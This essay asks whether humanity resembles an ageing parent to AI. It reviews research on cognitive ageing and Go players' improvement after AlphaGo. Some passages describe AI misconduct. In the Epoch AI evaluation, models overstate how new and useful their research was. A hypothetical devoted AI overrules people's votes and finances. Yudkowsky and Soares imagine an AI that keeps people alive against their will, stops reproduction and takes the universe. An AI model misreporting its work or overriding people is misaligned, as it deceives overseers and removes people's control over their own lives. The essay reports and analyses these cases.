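# Is humanity like an ageing parent? Relative and absolute decline in the age of AI

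## What it means to call humanity an ageing parent

Some writers on artificial intelligence compare humanity to an ageing parent and advanced AI to the parent's grown-up child. People made these systems and trained them on human writing, and the systems are now overtaking their makers in one field after another. On this view, a capable AI should treat humanity as a good son or daughter treats an elderly parent. In *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-intelligent Child?*, Nicolas Berggruen, the publisher of *Noema* magazine, regards AI systems as humanity's progeny and proposes to instil in them filial piety, the reverence for one's parents that is central to Confucian ethics. He hopes that even machines that could manage without more human input would then occasionally turn to their elders for wisdom and guidance. The roboticist Hans Moravec similarly imagined humanity in retirement, living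 on the work of its robot descendants.

The comparison is meant to guide conduct. It is not obvious what a far abler party owes a less able one, and many of the precedents, such as how people treat animals and how empires treated the peoples they conquered, are grim. Families offer a kinder precedent. Grown children often earn more than their parents and eventually surpass them physically, and most societies have fairly definite views on what the children then owe. A daughter who is better with money than her father, for example, does not gain a right to his bank account. If AI is to humanity as a grown child is to a parent, designers could have machines follow the rules of decent elder care more or less unchanged. But each of those rules is justified by some fact about parents, such as that they raised the child or can no longer manage the stairs, and the justification fails where no such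 fact is true of humanity.

### The mother and the baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies today's neural networks, reverses the roles, casting AI as the mother and humanity as the baby. In August 2025, he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should stop trying to dominate AI and make it motherly instead (Sasha Rogelberg, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*, 2025). He argued that a mother and her baby are the one known case in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one. In Toronto in spring 2026, he spoke of "AIs as our mothers and us as the babies", and hoped, on one of his slides, that such an AI would want humans "to realize their full but rather limited potential" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*).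 At a festival in Tenerife that October, he raised the harder question of whether a protective disposition would last in a system able to rewrite its own code (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, 2026).

Hinton wants humanity to survive by keeping some hold over a superior intelligence, whereas those who speak of filial piety mostly ask what that intelligence owes people. Still, both pictures yield advice about how to treat people, and the advice differs. A baby begins with almost no ability, so a good mother decides nearly everything at first and steps back as the child learns. An elderly parent begins with an adult's ability and may lose some of it, so a good son or daughter decides nothing on the parent's behalf at first and steps in only as far as the loss requires. The growing child therefore has to show that it can decide, while somebody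 else has to show that the old parent cannot. Hinton's remark about limited potential gives the mother more reason to keep deciding, since a baby with limited potential may never, by her standards, reach the age at which she ought to step back.

The LessWrong post *What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have with a superintelligence?* also proposes AI as the parent, but builds stepping back into the role from the start. This parent leaves people room to make their own mistakes and slowly removes the supports as they grow more competent. The post objects to casting humanity as the parent because calling AI the child implies that AI comes next, and so treats humanity's displacement as settled in advance. The objection has some force, since parents normally die before their children and somebody who uses the metaphor may import that expectation without noticing. But it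 applies to only one inference from the metaphor, and others are still valid. A man of forty can have a mother of sixty-five with decades ahead of her, and he still owes her respect.

The two family comparisons may also describe different stages of one relationship. Csaba Balogh argues in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, because it must first learn care from somebody. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) summarises a similar view held by the writer Brian Christian, who sees training an AI as something like raising a child, with the roles reversing once the AI becomes the more capable party. A child who was raised to care and has since outgrown the person who raised it looks a good deal like an adult with an older parent. Hinton's proposal therefore leads back to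 the filial comparison if one asks how the machine became a mother.

### Filial feeling and the human situation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think an AI is quite unlikely to have anything like filial feeling, as they explain in *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Almost all mammals and birds look after their young, but the young look after their parents in only a few species. Humans came to do so through a particular evolutionary history, with long childhoods, large groups, and grandparents who could still mind children and pass on what they knew. None of this is likely to be true of an AI. If developers did encourage a system to love its parents, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it would acquire a warped version of the feeling and might, for instance, keep people alive against their will.

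Balogh's experiments offer weak evidence for the opposite view. In small simulated worlds, networks that had learned a measure of care from a "mother" network kept avoiding needless harm after the mother was gone. But Balogh had defined harm in advance and built in a veto over harmful actions, and nobody can yet specify either for the real world.

Whether humanity's situation resembles an ageing parent's is a separate question from whether AI will care about people. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong and developers manage to build a perfectly devoted machine. If it thought people were frail when they were only slower than it, it might run their finances and overrule their votes out of devotion. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right and no AI ever cares for its makers, companies and legislatures would still have to choose rules for how AI systems treat people, and "as you would treat an old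 parent" would still be a candidate. In either case, somebody has to find out what condition humanity is in.

### Human ability, AI ability and the demands of daily life

"Decline" can mean several things, and three quantities help to distinguish them. Let H be human ability, meaning what people can do without help from AI. Let A be the ability of AI systems. Let D be the demands of daily life, meaning the level of ability a person needs to run their own affairs, hold down a job, sign a lease, or follow the news well enough to vote.

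- *Absolute decline* means that H is lower than it was. A person or group can do less than before.
- *Relative decline* means that H stays the same or grows while A grows faster, so that H becomes a smaller fraction of A.
- *Functional shortfall* means that H is below D, either because H fell or because D rose.

Suppose that human ability, H, stays at 100 while machine ability, A, rises from 50 to 1,000. People go from being twice as able as the machines to a tenth as able, which is a steep relative decline but not an absolute one. Whether they cope depends on D, the level of ability they need. If D stays at 60, they cope as well as before, with 40 to spare. If D rises to 150, they fall short by 50, even though their ability has not declined.

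| Case | H | A | D | Absolute decline | Relative decline | Functional shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50 | 60 | no | no | no |
| AI advances, life stays as it was | 100 | 1,000 | 60 | no | yes | no |
| AI advances, life becomes harder | 100 | 1,000 | 150 | no | yes | yes |
| People lose a little ability | 80 | 50 | 60 | yes | no | no |
| People lose a lot of ability | 40 | 50 | 60 | yes | no | yes |

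The frail parent of ordinary elder care belongs in the last row. The second row covers both a parent whose children have done better than she did and a humanity that AI has overtaken but otherwise left alone. A functional shortfall is a relation between H and D, so even a very large A cannot produce one by itself.

In the third row, people are 50 units short of what they need, and the AI is ahead of them by 900. An AI that helps according to their need supplies the missing 50. If it instead helps wherever it can do better than they can, it may end up doing all 900 units' worth of things for them.

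AI can still bring about the other two conditions indirectly. It may raise D, because if employers, banks and the other side's lawyers all use AI, somebody without it may no longer manage what used to be easy. It may also lower H through deskilling, the loss of skills that people stop practising, often because a tool does the work. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the large-scale version of this "human enfeeblement". He fears that people will hand over so much of their work that they forget how to maintain their own civilisation and become, in a phrase that Rousse quotes, "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse thinks that losing this knowledge is less dangerous than losing the capacity to care about anything: to notice that something matters, put it into words, commit to it without a guarantee and keep promises to one another about it. That too would be an absolute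 decline, in a part of H that no examination tests. But Rousse's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it establishes a way H could fall, not that H has fallen.

### An uneven gap

A person has different levels of ability at arithmetic, dressing a wound and telling when a friend is upset, and each ability has its own A and D. The gap between people and AI varies greatly from task to task, with some extreme cases in the autumn of 2026.

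In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that the company had written out its results in full in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that is probably more Lean than humans have ever written, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day, using several proof checkers, that all the steps were valid.

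A much poorer result came between those two announcements, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) by David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. It compared their inventions with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Fable 5's invention brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much it slowed training. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments, so chance could make their results look better, and their write-ups overstated how new and useful the work was.

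Two newer models still did not match the published technique, even though it had probably been in their training data. AI can evidently speed up a laboratory a great deal even if it is bad at coming up with new ideas. The evaluation group METR investigated Anthropic's research that same autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI is doing some of the research.

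AI also lags in physical work. Robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). This may not last, because progress has sped up. On five robot-control benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least four times in five rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

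Daily life does not require anyone to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so D is practically nil where A exceeds H the most, and the gap there does not affect whether people cope. Daily life does require cooking, washing, dressing and getting about, which are the tasks frail parents most often need help with and the ones machines still do least reliably. For now, then, humanity's profile is nearly the opposite of the typical frail parent's. The parent may need help bathing but still have good judgement, while humanity can bathe itself but has lost its lead in certain kinds of thinking. Office work lies somewhere in between. D could rise quickly there, and a shortfall could arise without any further breakthrough in robotics.

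### Three places where the comparison may fail

Old people's abilities usually decline eventually, but human abilities need not decline when AI overtakes them. This difference matters most for the right to decide. On a *threshold view of competence*, people may decide for themselves if they have enough ability for the decision, however able others are, so a rise in A doesn't affect that right. On a *relative view of competence*, the right depends on how a person's ability compares with that of others, so a large enough rise in A could take it away from everybody. The philosopher Daniel Wikler has raised this problem by imagining an intellectually enhanced majority that regards everyone else as incompetent.

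Humanity is also not near death, at least not in the way an old parent is. A woman of ninety has few years left whatever anybody does, and her family and doctors can sensibly plan around that, but a species has no set lifespan. AI might kill people, and BetaKit notes that Hinton has put the chance of it wiping out humanity within thirty years at between 10 and 20 percent. But a soldier of twenty can be in mortal danger without being old, and such danger calls for protection rather than the arrangements that suit somebody's last months.

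Humanity may choose to depend on AI, as a passenger chooses to rely on a pilot, whereas a parent who has a stroke does not choose to depend on others. *Chosen dependence* is reliance on others that a capable person or group has agreed to. It matters a great deal whether it remains *revocable*, meaning that whoever agreed to it can end it in practice. A firm that dismissed its bookkeepers ten years ago may be unable to stop using its accounting software, even though it is formally free to. It is also unclear who agrees to depend on AI, because humanity has no single will, and many people will come to depend on it because an employer or a government decided that they should.

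None of these differences is guaranteed to persist. Deskilling could undo the first of them, a catastrophe the second, and plain habit the third.

### Seven norms of elder care and what each rests on

An *elder-care norm* is a rule about how to treat an ageing parent. Seven such norms cover most of what people ordinarily expect of a good son or daughter, and they rest on four grounds.

| Norm | What it asks of the adult child | Ground |
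|---|---|---|
| Gratitude and respect | Honour the parent for what they did and who they are | Shared past |
| Presumption of capacity | Assume that the parent can decide until there is evidence that they cannot | Present ability |
| Guardianship | Make the parent's decisions, by lawful arrangement, where the parent cannot | Present ability |
| Help no greater than needed | Leave the parent to do whatever they still can | Dependence |
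| Secure upkeep | See that the parent reliably has what they need to live on | Dependence |
| Adapted surroundings | Change the home and its routines to suit the parent's abilities | Dependence |
| End-of-life priorities | Put comfort, farewells and the settling of affairs before long-term plans | Nearness to death |

Gratitude and respect are owed for what a parent did in the past, so no change in H, A or D can alter them. A parent at the height of her powers has the same claim to them as a parent in a nursing home. Berggruen cites Confucius, who said that feeding one's parents is not enough, since people do as much for their dogs and horses. Any doubt about whether AI owes humanity gratitude and respect concerns what humanity did in the past. Parents bring up a child at least partly for the child's own sake, whereas companies build AI systems to sell them, and most of the people whose writing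 was used in training did not know they were helping to bring up an AI.

Guardianship and the presumption of capacity both depend on what the parent can do now. The presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever would take a decision away from the parent. If someone meets that burden, guardianship may follow for that decision. How clever the guardian is matters only if one accepts the relative view of competence.

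Dependence supports three norms. Help makes up the difference between D and H, and adapted surroundings, such as a ramp or a form in plain language, reduce D. Secure upkeep means that the parent's living does not depend on the child's mood. The psychologist Alison Gopnik defends the limit on help. As Rousse reports, she holds that a good caregiver supports the other person's own agency and does not aim at a predetermined outcome. Christian, whom Rousse also discusses, adds that carers often act against what a person wants at the moment for that person's own good. This is unobjectionable when a toddler refuses medicine, but when a mother of seventy has all her faculties, it conflicts with the presumption of capacity, and she would be right to resent it. General advice about care is therefore of limited use until one knows which kind of dependant it concerns.

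End-of-life priorities have the narrowest justification of these norms, and applying them by mistake could do the most damage. In one outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine from a warped filial love, an AI prevents people from reproducing, gives the last generation a modestly comfortable environment and takes the rest of the universe for itself. Modest comfort would be a large part of good care for someone who really was dying.

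## Older people outscored by later generations

Part of the apparent decline in elderly people is only relative, even though the elderly parent is supposed to be a plain case of absolute decline, unlike humanity. Older people score lower than the young on tests of reasoning and memory. Some have lost that much ability since their own youth. Others can still do nearly everything they could at thirty, and score lower because people born later do better than they ever did. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how much of the gap each cause explains.

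### Testing different people once or the same people twice

A *cross-sectional* study compares people of different ages who are tested at about the same time. A *longitudinal* study retests the same people as they grow older. The two can lead to very different conclusions about ageing. Suppose that nobody's score changes after the age of twenty, but each generation starts adult life ten points above the generation born twenty years earlier.

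| Year of birth | Score in 2000 | Score in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 90 (aged 60) | 90 (aged 80) |
| 1960 | 100 (aged 40) | 100 (aged 60) |
| 1980 | 110 (aged 20) | 110 (aged 40) |

In 2020, the three groups score 110 at forty, 100 at sixty and 90 at eighty, but nobody's score has fallen since 2000. A researcher who tests them only in 2020 may wrongly conclude that people lose ten points every twenty years. The eighty-year-olds have undergone a relative decline but no absolute decline. Younger people take the place of AI in this comparison.

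A cross-sectional study can also produce the opposite error and hide a real loss. If everybody lost ten points every twenty years, and each generation also started ten points below the last, all ages would score the same in any given year.

Schaie (2011) points out in *Historical Influences on Aging and Behavior* that a test score may depend on a person's age, their year of birth and the year of the test, and that any two of these determine the third. When everyone takes the test in the same year, the older people were also born earlier. Longitudinal studies test the same people again when they are older, but by then the world has changed and the participants have seen the test before.

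### The Seattle Longitudinal Study

K. Warner Schaie began the best-known attempt to separate the effects of ageing from those of generation in 1956, as a doctoral project at the University of Washington. He tested 500 members of a large prepaid medical plan in Seattle, aged from 21 to 70. In 1963 he retested as many of them as he could find and added a new random sample, and his team repeated both steps every seven years. According to *Cognition in Healthy Aging*, 4,850 adults eventually took the five main tests, and 2,777 of them took them again seven years later.

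*What Can We Learn From Longitudinal Studies of Adult Development?* (Schaie, 2005) compares the two designs' results for six abilities. The results are in standard deviations (SDs), which measure how widely scores spread. Someone one SD below a group's average scores lower than about 84% of the group.

| Ability | Older groups score significantly lower from | Retested people reliably decline by | Difference between generations, over 70 years of births |
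|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive reasoning | 46 | 67 | later-born higher by about 1 SD |
| Perceptual speed | 46 | 60 | later-born higher by about 1 SD |
| Spatial orientation | 46 | 67 | later-born higher by 0.6 SD |
| Verbal memory | 39 | 67 | later-born higher by 0.7 SD |
| Numeric ability | little difference between ages | 60 | later-born slightly lower |
| Verbal comprehension | little difference between ages | 81 | small rise, then a fall |

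On the first four abilities, decline seems to start some fourteen to twenty-eight years earlier if one compares age groups than if one follows individuals. For numeric ability, comparing age groups hides the decline instead. The people Schaie retested lost this ability early and steeply, but old and young scored much alike in any one year because earlier generations had been better at arithmetic to begin with.

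In 1974, Schaie and Gisela Labouvie-Vief analysed the first fourteen years of data and found no decisive loss of intellectual ability for most of adult life. They argued that when culture and technology change quickly, old people are deficient mainly by comparison with the young, and that this comparison does not show how anyone aged.

Schaie's team also tested participants' grown-up children and compared them with their parents at similar ages. The children did better at word meanings, spatial tasks and reasoning, while the parents did better at arithmetic and at producing words quickly. The children also seemed to age more slowly. Between their mid-sixties and early seventies, the parents declined significantly on five of six abilities and the children on two.

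Schooling probably explains much of the difference. Schaie cites research that traced one exercise through mathematics textbooks, in which the student cuts out a flat triangle and folds it into a solid. It appeared in a college textbook in 1894, a seventh-grade one in 1955 and a third-grade one in 1971, and by 1991 first-graders were doing a simple version. A woman who left school in 1930 may never have seen a puzzle that her great-grandchildren did at six. If so, her low score on a spatial test is not evidence that her mind has declined.

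Schaie attributes the lower scores of older groups to brain disease, disuse and obsolescence. Disease and disuse both reduce a person's abilities, though practice may reverse the effects of disuse. Obsolescence means that a person's skills stay the same while the world comes to require different ones. It often brings a functional shortfall as well as a relative decline, because jobs start to require more than the person ever learned. Schaie adds that employers tend to offer retraining to younger staff, which makes the shortfall worse.

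Schaie and his colleague Sherry Willis also tried to treat the two conditions. They checked which people aged 64 and over had declined over the previous fourteen years and which had held steady, then gave both groups five one-hour lessons in reasoning or spatial strategy. Scores rose by about half an SD on average. About 40% of those who had declined returned to their level of fourteen years before. Those who had held steady had no decline to reverse, so the lessons gave them new education of a kind younger people had already had at school.

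Average cognitive ability still declines in old age. *The Seattle Longitudinal Study of Adult Cognitive Development* (Schaie and Willis, 2010) reports an average loss of less than 0.2 SD before sixty and about one SD by eighty-one for most abilities. But even at eighty-one, fewer than half of participants had reliably declined over the previous seven years.

### Salthouse's objection

Timothy Salthouse, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, thinks the retested people only appear to hold steady. People do better on a test they have taken before, and this improvement may cancel out a real loss. In *When does age-related cognitive decline begin?* (2009), Salthouse reports on 2,350 healthy adults between 18 and 60 who took twelve tests of reasoning, spatial ability, memory and speed. Average scores peaked between ages 22 and 27. Average scores at 60 were lower than at 18 by about one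 standard deviation for speed and spatial ability, and by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations for reasoning and memory.

He then estimated the effect of practice in three ways, one of which was to have 139 people repeat the tests within about two weeks, too soon for ageing to matter. Nearly all the estimates were positive and larger than the losses that the cross-sectional comparison implied for two and a half years of ageing. He also points out that older laboratory animals do worse than younger ones even though every generation grows up in much the same conditions. Brain scans of the same people over time show shrinkage at least as large as the difference between age groups, and having been scanned before does not affect brain volume.

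Replying in the same journal, Schaie (2009) objects in *"When does age-related cognitive decline begin?" Salthouse again reifies the "cross-sectional fallacy"* that Salthouse never controlled for generation. He also thinks that a retest within fourteen days picks up day-to-day fluctuation as well as practice. He says the accepted method is to compare randomly chosen people of the same age, some taking the test for the first time and others for the second. Salthouse had made a comparison of this kind, but with volunteers who answered advertisements and flyers, so Schaie's complaint is only partly fair.

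Another of Salthouse's arguments against the generational explanation was that scores differ between groups only five or ten years apart in age, and he doubted that generations change so quickly. But small, steady gains would be enough to produce these differences. *Birth cohort differences in cognitive performance in 75- and 80-year-olds* cites an average rise of about 0.3 IQ points a year in America, part of the worldwide rise known as the Flynn effect. One SD is 15 IQ points, so this is 0.02 SD a year. By Salthouse's own figures, the scores of adults under sixty differ by 0.02 to 0.03 SD for each year of age. The tests are not the same, but a rise of the usual size could account for most of the difference between ages.

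Salthouse's best evidence came later, in *Aging Cognition Unconfounded by Prior Test Experience* (2014), which compared people born in the same years but tested in different years, each only once. For example, people who were 25 in 1984 can be compared with others of the same birth year who were 32 in 1991. This removes the effects of both generation and practice. Scores still fell with age, much as cross-sectional studies suggest, in a Swedish project, in Salthouse's own and in the Seattle data themselves. In Seattle, verbal memory fell at every age, and reasoning and speed fell after about forty.

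This comparison is a serious problem for the view that ability declines little before sixty, but it depends on recruiting equally able people each time. If the volunteers of 1998 were slightly less able for their generation than those of 1984, the comparison would show a decline that no individual had undergone. Salthouse adjusted for this in his own project, but the Swedish and Seattle projects had not measured it directly.

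Dropout biases longitudinal results in the same direction as practice. Low scorers tend to leave long-running studies, as *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* points out, so the results understate decline with age. More than four in ten of the Seattle participants missed the seven-year retest. Schaie's fresh samples help him estimate the bias but cannot recover the scores of people who left.

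### Newer evidence

The most favourable recent result comes from a German study, *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025), in which a national sample of 3,263 adults aged 16 to 65 took literacy and numeracy tests twice, about three and a half years apart. Individuals' literacy rose until age 46 and their numeracy until 41, although a comparison of age groups would suggest that literacy falls steadily from age 20. Among workers who used these skills more than average, neither declined before 65, whereas among the rest decline began in the mid-thirties. This does not prove that use preserves the skills, because people who use these skills more may differ in other ways from people who use them less.

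Practice may have raised the German scores a little, but probably not much. On the four tests where Salthouse could measure how fast the benefit of practice wore off, he estimated that the gain between sittings would disappear within 1.6 to 3.6 years. The people who returned for the German retest were slightly more able than those who didn't, but the difference was about the same at every age.

*Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* (2026) is closer to Salthouse's view. It pools retests of 14,389 adults in China, the United States and the Czech Republic and finds that decline begins between the ages of 31 and 40. The early loss was small, at 1.2 points out of 100, but became much faster after sixty. The evidence as a whole suggests that speed and memory start to decline well before sixty in many people, but by less than comparisons with young people imply. Schaie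 and Salthouse both accept that vocabulary and general knowledge last much longer.

Generational gains may be ending in some places. *Trends in cognitive outcomes in middle-aged Americans across three birth cohorts* (Brown, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,852 people who joined an American survey at 50 to 56. Those born between 1954 and 1959 started with an average cognitive score of 17.3 out of 27, against 18.0 for those born between 1942 and 1947, but then declined more slowly. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) found that most abilities rose after 1992 among applicants to be Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, but verbal analogies fell.

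Elsewhere the gains continue. In *Cohort trends in intrinsic capacity in England and China* (2024), people born in 1950 scored higher at 68 on a combined measure of physical and mental capacity than people born in 1940 had at 62. Researchers dispute whether there is a general reversal, and some attribute apparent reversals to changes in the tests, as *To g or Not to g?* (2026) notes. If the young do start to score lower, old people will move up in the ranking without improving.

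### Sparrow on enhancements that go out of date

In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow considers what a person loses when her abilities hold steady but others overtake her. He imagines drugs, implants and genetic changes that make people abler than any human now alive, and that improve about as fast as consumer electronics. Many of these enhancements could not be updated. Parents can select an embryo only once per child, for example, and a brain implant may work only if surgeons fit it while the brain is still developing. A woman who got the best memory available would then spend most of her life among younger people with better memories.

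Sparrow distinguishes *positional goods*, which people value for the advantage they give over others, from *absolute goods*, which people value in themselves. Many things are both. A good memory lets the woman enjoy long novels and helps her get a job ahead of somebody more forgetful. Other philosophers had already worried that people would enhance themselves for rank alone and cancel out one another's gains. Sparrow thinks the problem arises even if she wants the memory only for the novels, because she still has to compete with people who remember more.

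Sparrow calls some of the resulting disadvantages objective, because they affect a person's dealings with others however she feels about them. People are now at the height of their powers, relative to others, for perhaps twenty or thirty years. In the world Sparrow imagines, this period shrinks to two or three years in their early twenties, and they work furiously to make the most of it. After that they lose their chance of the leading positions, and a new inequality arises between people born only a few years apart. Older people may even struggle to understand the young. An outdated enhancement can also leave someone worse off than having no enhancement. In Sparrow's example, a person never learns to read because an implant connects him to the internet, and the implant stops working when its manufacturer goes out of business.

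The subjective harms include regret at not having waited for a better model, and status anxiety. Every day the woman meets people who have what she lacks, in a society that treats such things as marks of worth. Sparrow concludes that it may be rational for each person to take an enhancement if others can, and also rational for everybody to prefer that nobody could. He would allow governments to restrict such enhancements.

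Sparrow acknowledges that his argument depends on several conditions. Progress must be fast and continuing, but not so explosive that nobody can predict anything. People must be unable to update themselves, and society must remain competitive. If progress were slow enough to give people three or four decades near the top, he thinks the result would be acceptable because it would be close enough to ordinary life. The Seattle generations are in roughly this position, since a gain of one standard deviation over seventy years of births leaves a person plenty of time for a career.

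Sparrow also doubts that the abler newcomers would look after those they have overtaken, as children might look after ageing parents. He writes that wealthy Californians already live about twice as long as poor people in sub-Saharan Africa and do little about the gap. He concedes that shared wealth could leave the overtaken better off materially, but suspects that they would still feel worse off, because richer societies have not become correspondingly happier. A good part of his case depends on that finding, which he acknowledges economists dispute.

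### When the one who overtakes is a machine

AI improves fast enough for Sparrow's argument, but it is less clear that the harms he describes would follow. His newcomers want the same posts and admiration as the people they overtake, while an AI system may not compete for either. Suppose twenty people stand for five seats on a town council, and a machine that could do the work better than any of them does not stand. The same five people win, and their rank among people doesn't change, nor do the goods that depend on it.

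A translator can still lose her income if an agency gives her work to an AI system, even though the system has no use for a salary. Being outscored by AI therefore brings the same kinds of objective loss as being outscored by younger people, wherever somebody else allocates the good by performance. People avoid these losses only if the owners of the machines, as well as the machines, stay out of the competition. AI can also change how people rank against each other if some learn more from it than others, as younger professional Go players did from the new Go programs.

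The subjective harms carry over less well to AI. Sparrow's woman can tell herself that she would have had the better memory if her parents had waited a year, but being born later would not have made anyone a machine. A translator may well still regret the ten years she spent learning Finnish. Envy is probably weaker too. Few people are ashamed that a crane can lift more than they can, and their neighbours don't think less of them for it. It may be different for a mathematician who took pride in doing what nothing else could do.

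The man who never learned to read is in trouble because the device he depended on stopped working, whether or not anybody has overtaken him. AI could put people in the same position on a large scale, but their problem would then be a functional shortfall. If people keep their abilities, their incomes and a world they can manage in, being outstripped by a machine does them rather little harm, apart from some lost pride.

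### A father at sixty and at eighty-one

Suppose a man of sixty has a daughter of thirty. In the Seattle data, reasoning scores rose by about one SD over seventy years of births, so being born thirty years later gives her a lead of about 0.4 SD. People his age have lost less than 0.2 SD on average since youth, so at least two thirds of the gap between them is relative decline. When he is eighty-one, her generation's lead is still 0.4 SD, but he has lost about one SD himself, so about 70% of the gap is absolute decline.

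Salthouse would count more of the gap as absolute decline. If his cross-sectional figures reflect real loss, the father had already lost 0.6 to 0.7 SD in reasoning by sixty, and most of the gap at that age was absolute. But hardly anyone disputes that both kinds of decline occur in the same people, or that absolute decline becomes much faster late in life.

Until then, humanity differs from an ageing parent mainly in how much of its decline is relative. Its relative decline is far steeper than any parent's, while its absolute decline may so far be nil. It has more in common with the man of sixty than with the man of eighty-one. Families still let a man of sixty sign his own cheques, and a court judging his capacity would ask whether he understood what he was signing, without comparing him with his daughter.

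## Professional Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players are the clearest case so far of people whom AI has surpassed without making them less able. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee had expected to win all five. DeepMind's chief executive recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) that more than 200 million people watched. Within about a year, the best professionals had no realistic chance of beating the top programs without a handicap.

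This relative decline could hardly be steeper. It is unusually easy to check whether the players also declined in absolute terms, because move-by-move records of professional games go back decades.

### Grading a move

Before 2016 nobody could grade a champion's moves with much authority, since no better player existed. A superhuman program can grade them by estimating the player's chance of winning after the program's best move and after the move the player actually made. If those estimates are 60% and 57%, the player's move lowered the estimated chance of winning by three percentage points.

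The program can grade a game from 1950 and one from last week by the same standard, so it can be used to compare players across generations. Rankings can't be used this way, because they stay the same if everybody improves equally.

The program's grades agree with the results of games between humans. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) reports that winners' moves were graded higher on average than losers' moves. This helps answer the concern that the grades are circular, since players who copy a program's style will naturally score well when that program grades them.

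### The early findings

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used the Go program KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, looking only at the first sixty moves of each game. The quality of these moves was almost flat from 1950 to 2015, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The analysis allowed for differences between individual players, so the rise is not just the result of a better generation replacing an older one.

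Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that made the sequence of play different from every earlier game in their records. After 2016, this move tended to come sooner. Before then, such moves had reduced a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than familiar moves did. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.1 points.

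*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) covered a shorter period and used a different program, Leela Zero, to grade 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals. The moves were the first thirty of each game from 2015 to 2019. Before professionals could use a superhuman program themselves, the average move lowered the player's estimated chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards the average loss was about 0.76 points smaller, an improvement of some 30%. Players also made fewer serious errors, and the worst mistake in a game became smaller.

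Players under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points more than older players. Their win rate also rose by about three percentage points, which is a useful check because it doesn't depend on a program's evaluation of their moves.

### The defeat and the teaching tool

Professionals seem to have learned very little from the defeat itself. Shin, Kim and Kim graded 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020 and found that play hardly improved in the nineteen months after Lee's loss. During that time, professionals could study AlphaGo's games against Lee and, from May 2017, fifty games DeepMind released that the program had played against itself. But these games showed only which moves AlphaGo had made, and players argued heatedly about the reasons for them.

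Play improved markedly after October 2017, when Leela Zero became available for anyone to download. With this program and the tools that developers built around it, players could enter any position and see the winning chance of each promising move and the likely continuation. Players who disagreed could try another move and see at once how much it lowered their chance of winning. Choi and colleagues put the start of the improvement somewhat earlier, in February 2017, when an update made an older program, Leela, stronger than the best humans. Even that was eleven months after the match, whereas an improvement caused by wounded pride or harder work should have begun in the spring of 2016.

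Military service in South Korea provides a further test. Most young men there must serve for 18 to 24 months, and professionals in the army had neither the time nor the computers to study with the new programs. Shin, Kim and Kim found that these players did not improve, although they presumably knew about Lee's defeat. Army life alone probably does not explain this, since players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, played about as well as those who did not serve. But the conscripts were also cut off from colleagues who were using the programs, and missing those conversations may partly explain why they did not improve.

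Choi and colleagues made a similar comparison between countries. Japan took much less interest in AlphaGo than China or South Korea did, to judge by internet searches, and its professionals improved less.

### Learning or memorising

Shin and colleagues considered whether professionals had only memorised the program's moves. They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice and found that the rest had also improved. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too. By move 21, 99% of games differ from every earlier game, so players could hardly have memorised what to play. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's choice.

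A competitive player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that these tests are based on a misunderstanding of how people memorise Go. Players learn *joseki*, standard sequences for a single corner, rather than whole boards, and in the opening the corners barely affect one another. One of the blogger's practice games became unique at move 7, but at move 36 both players were still following patterns they knew by heart. The improvement in moves other than the program's first choice also proves little, because an opening position often has ten or more moves of nearly equal value, and experts know most of them.

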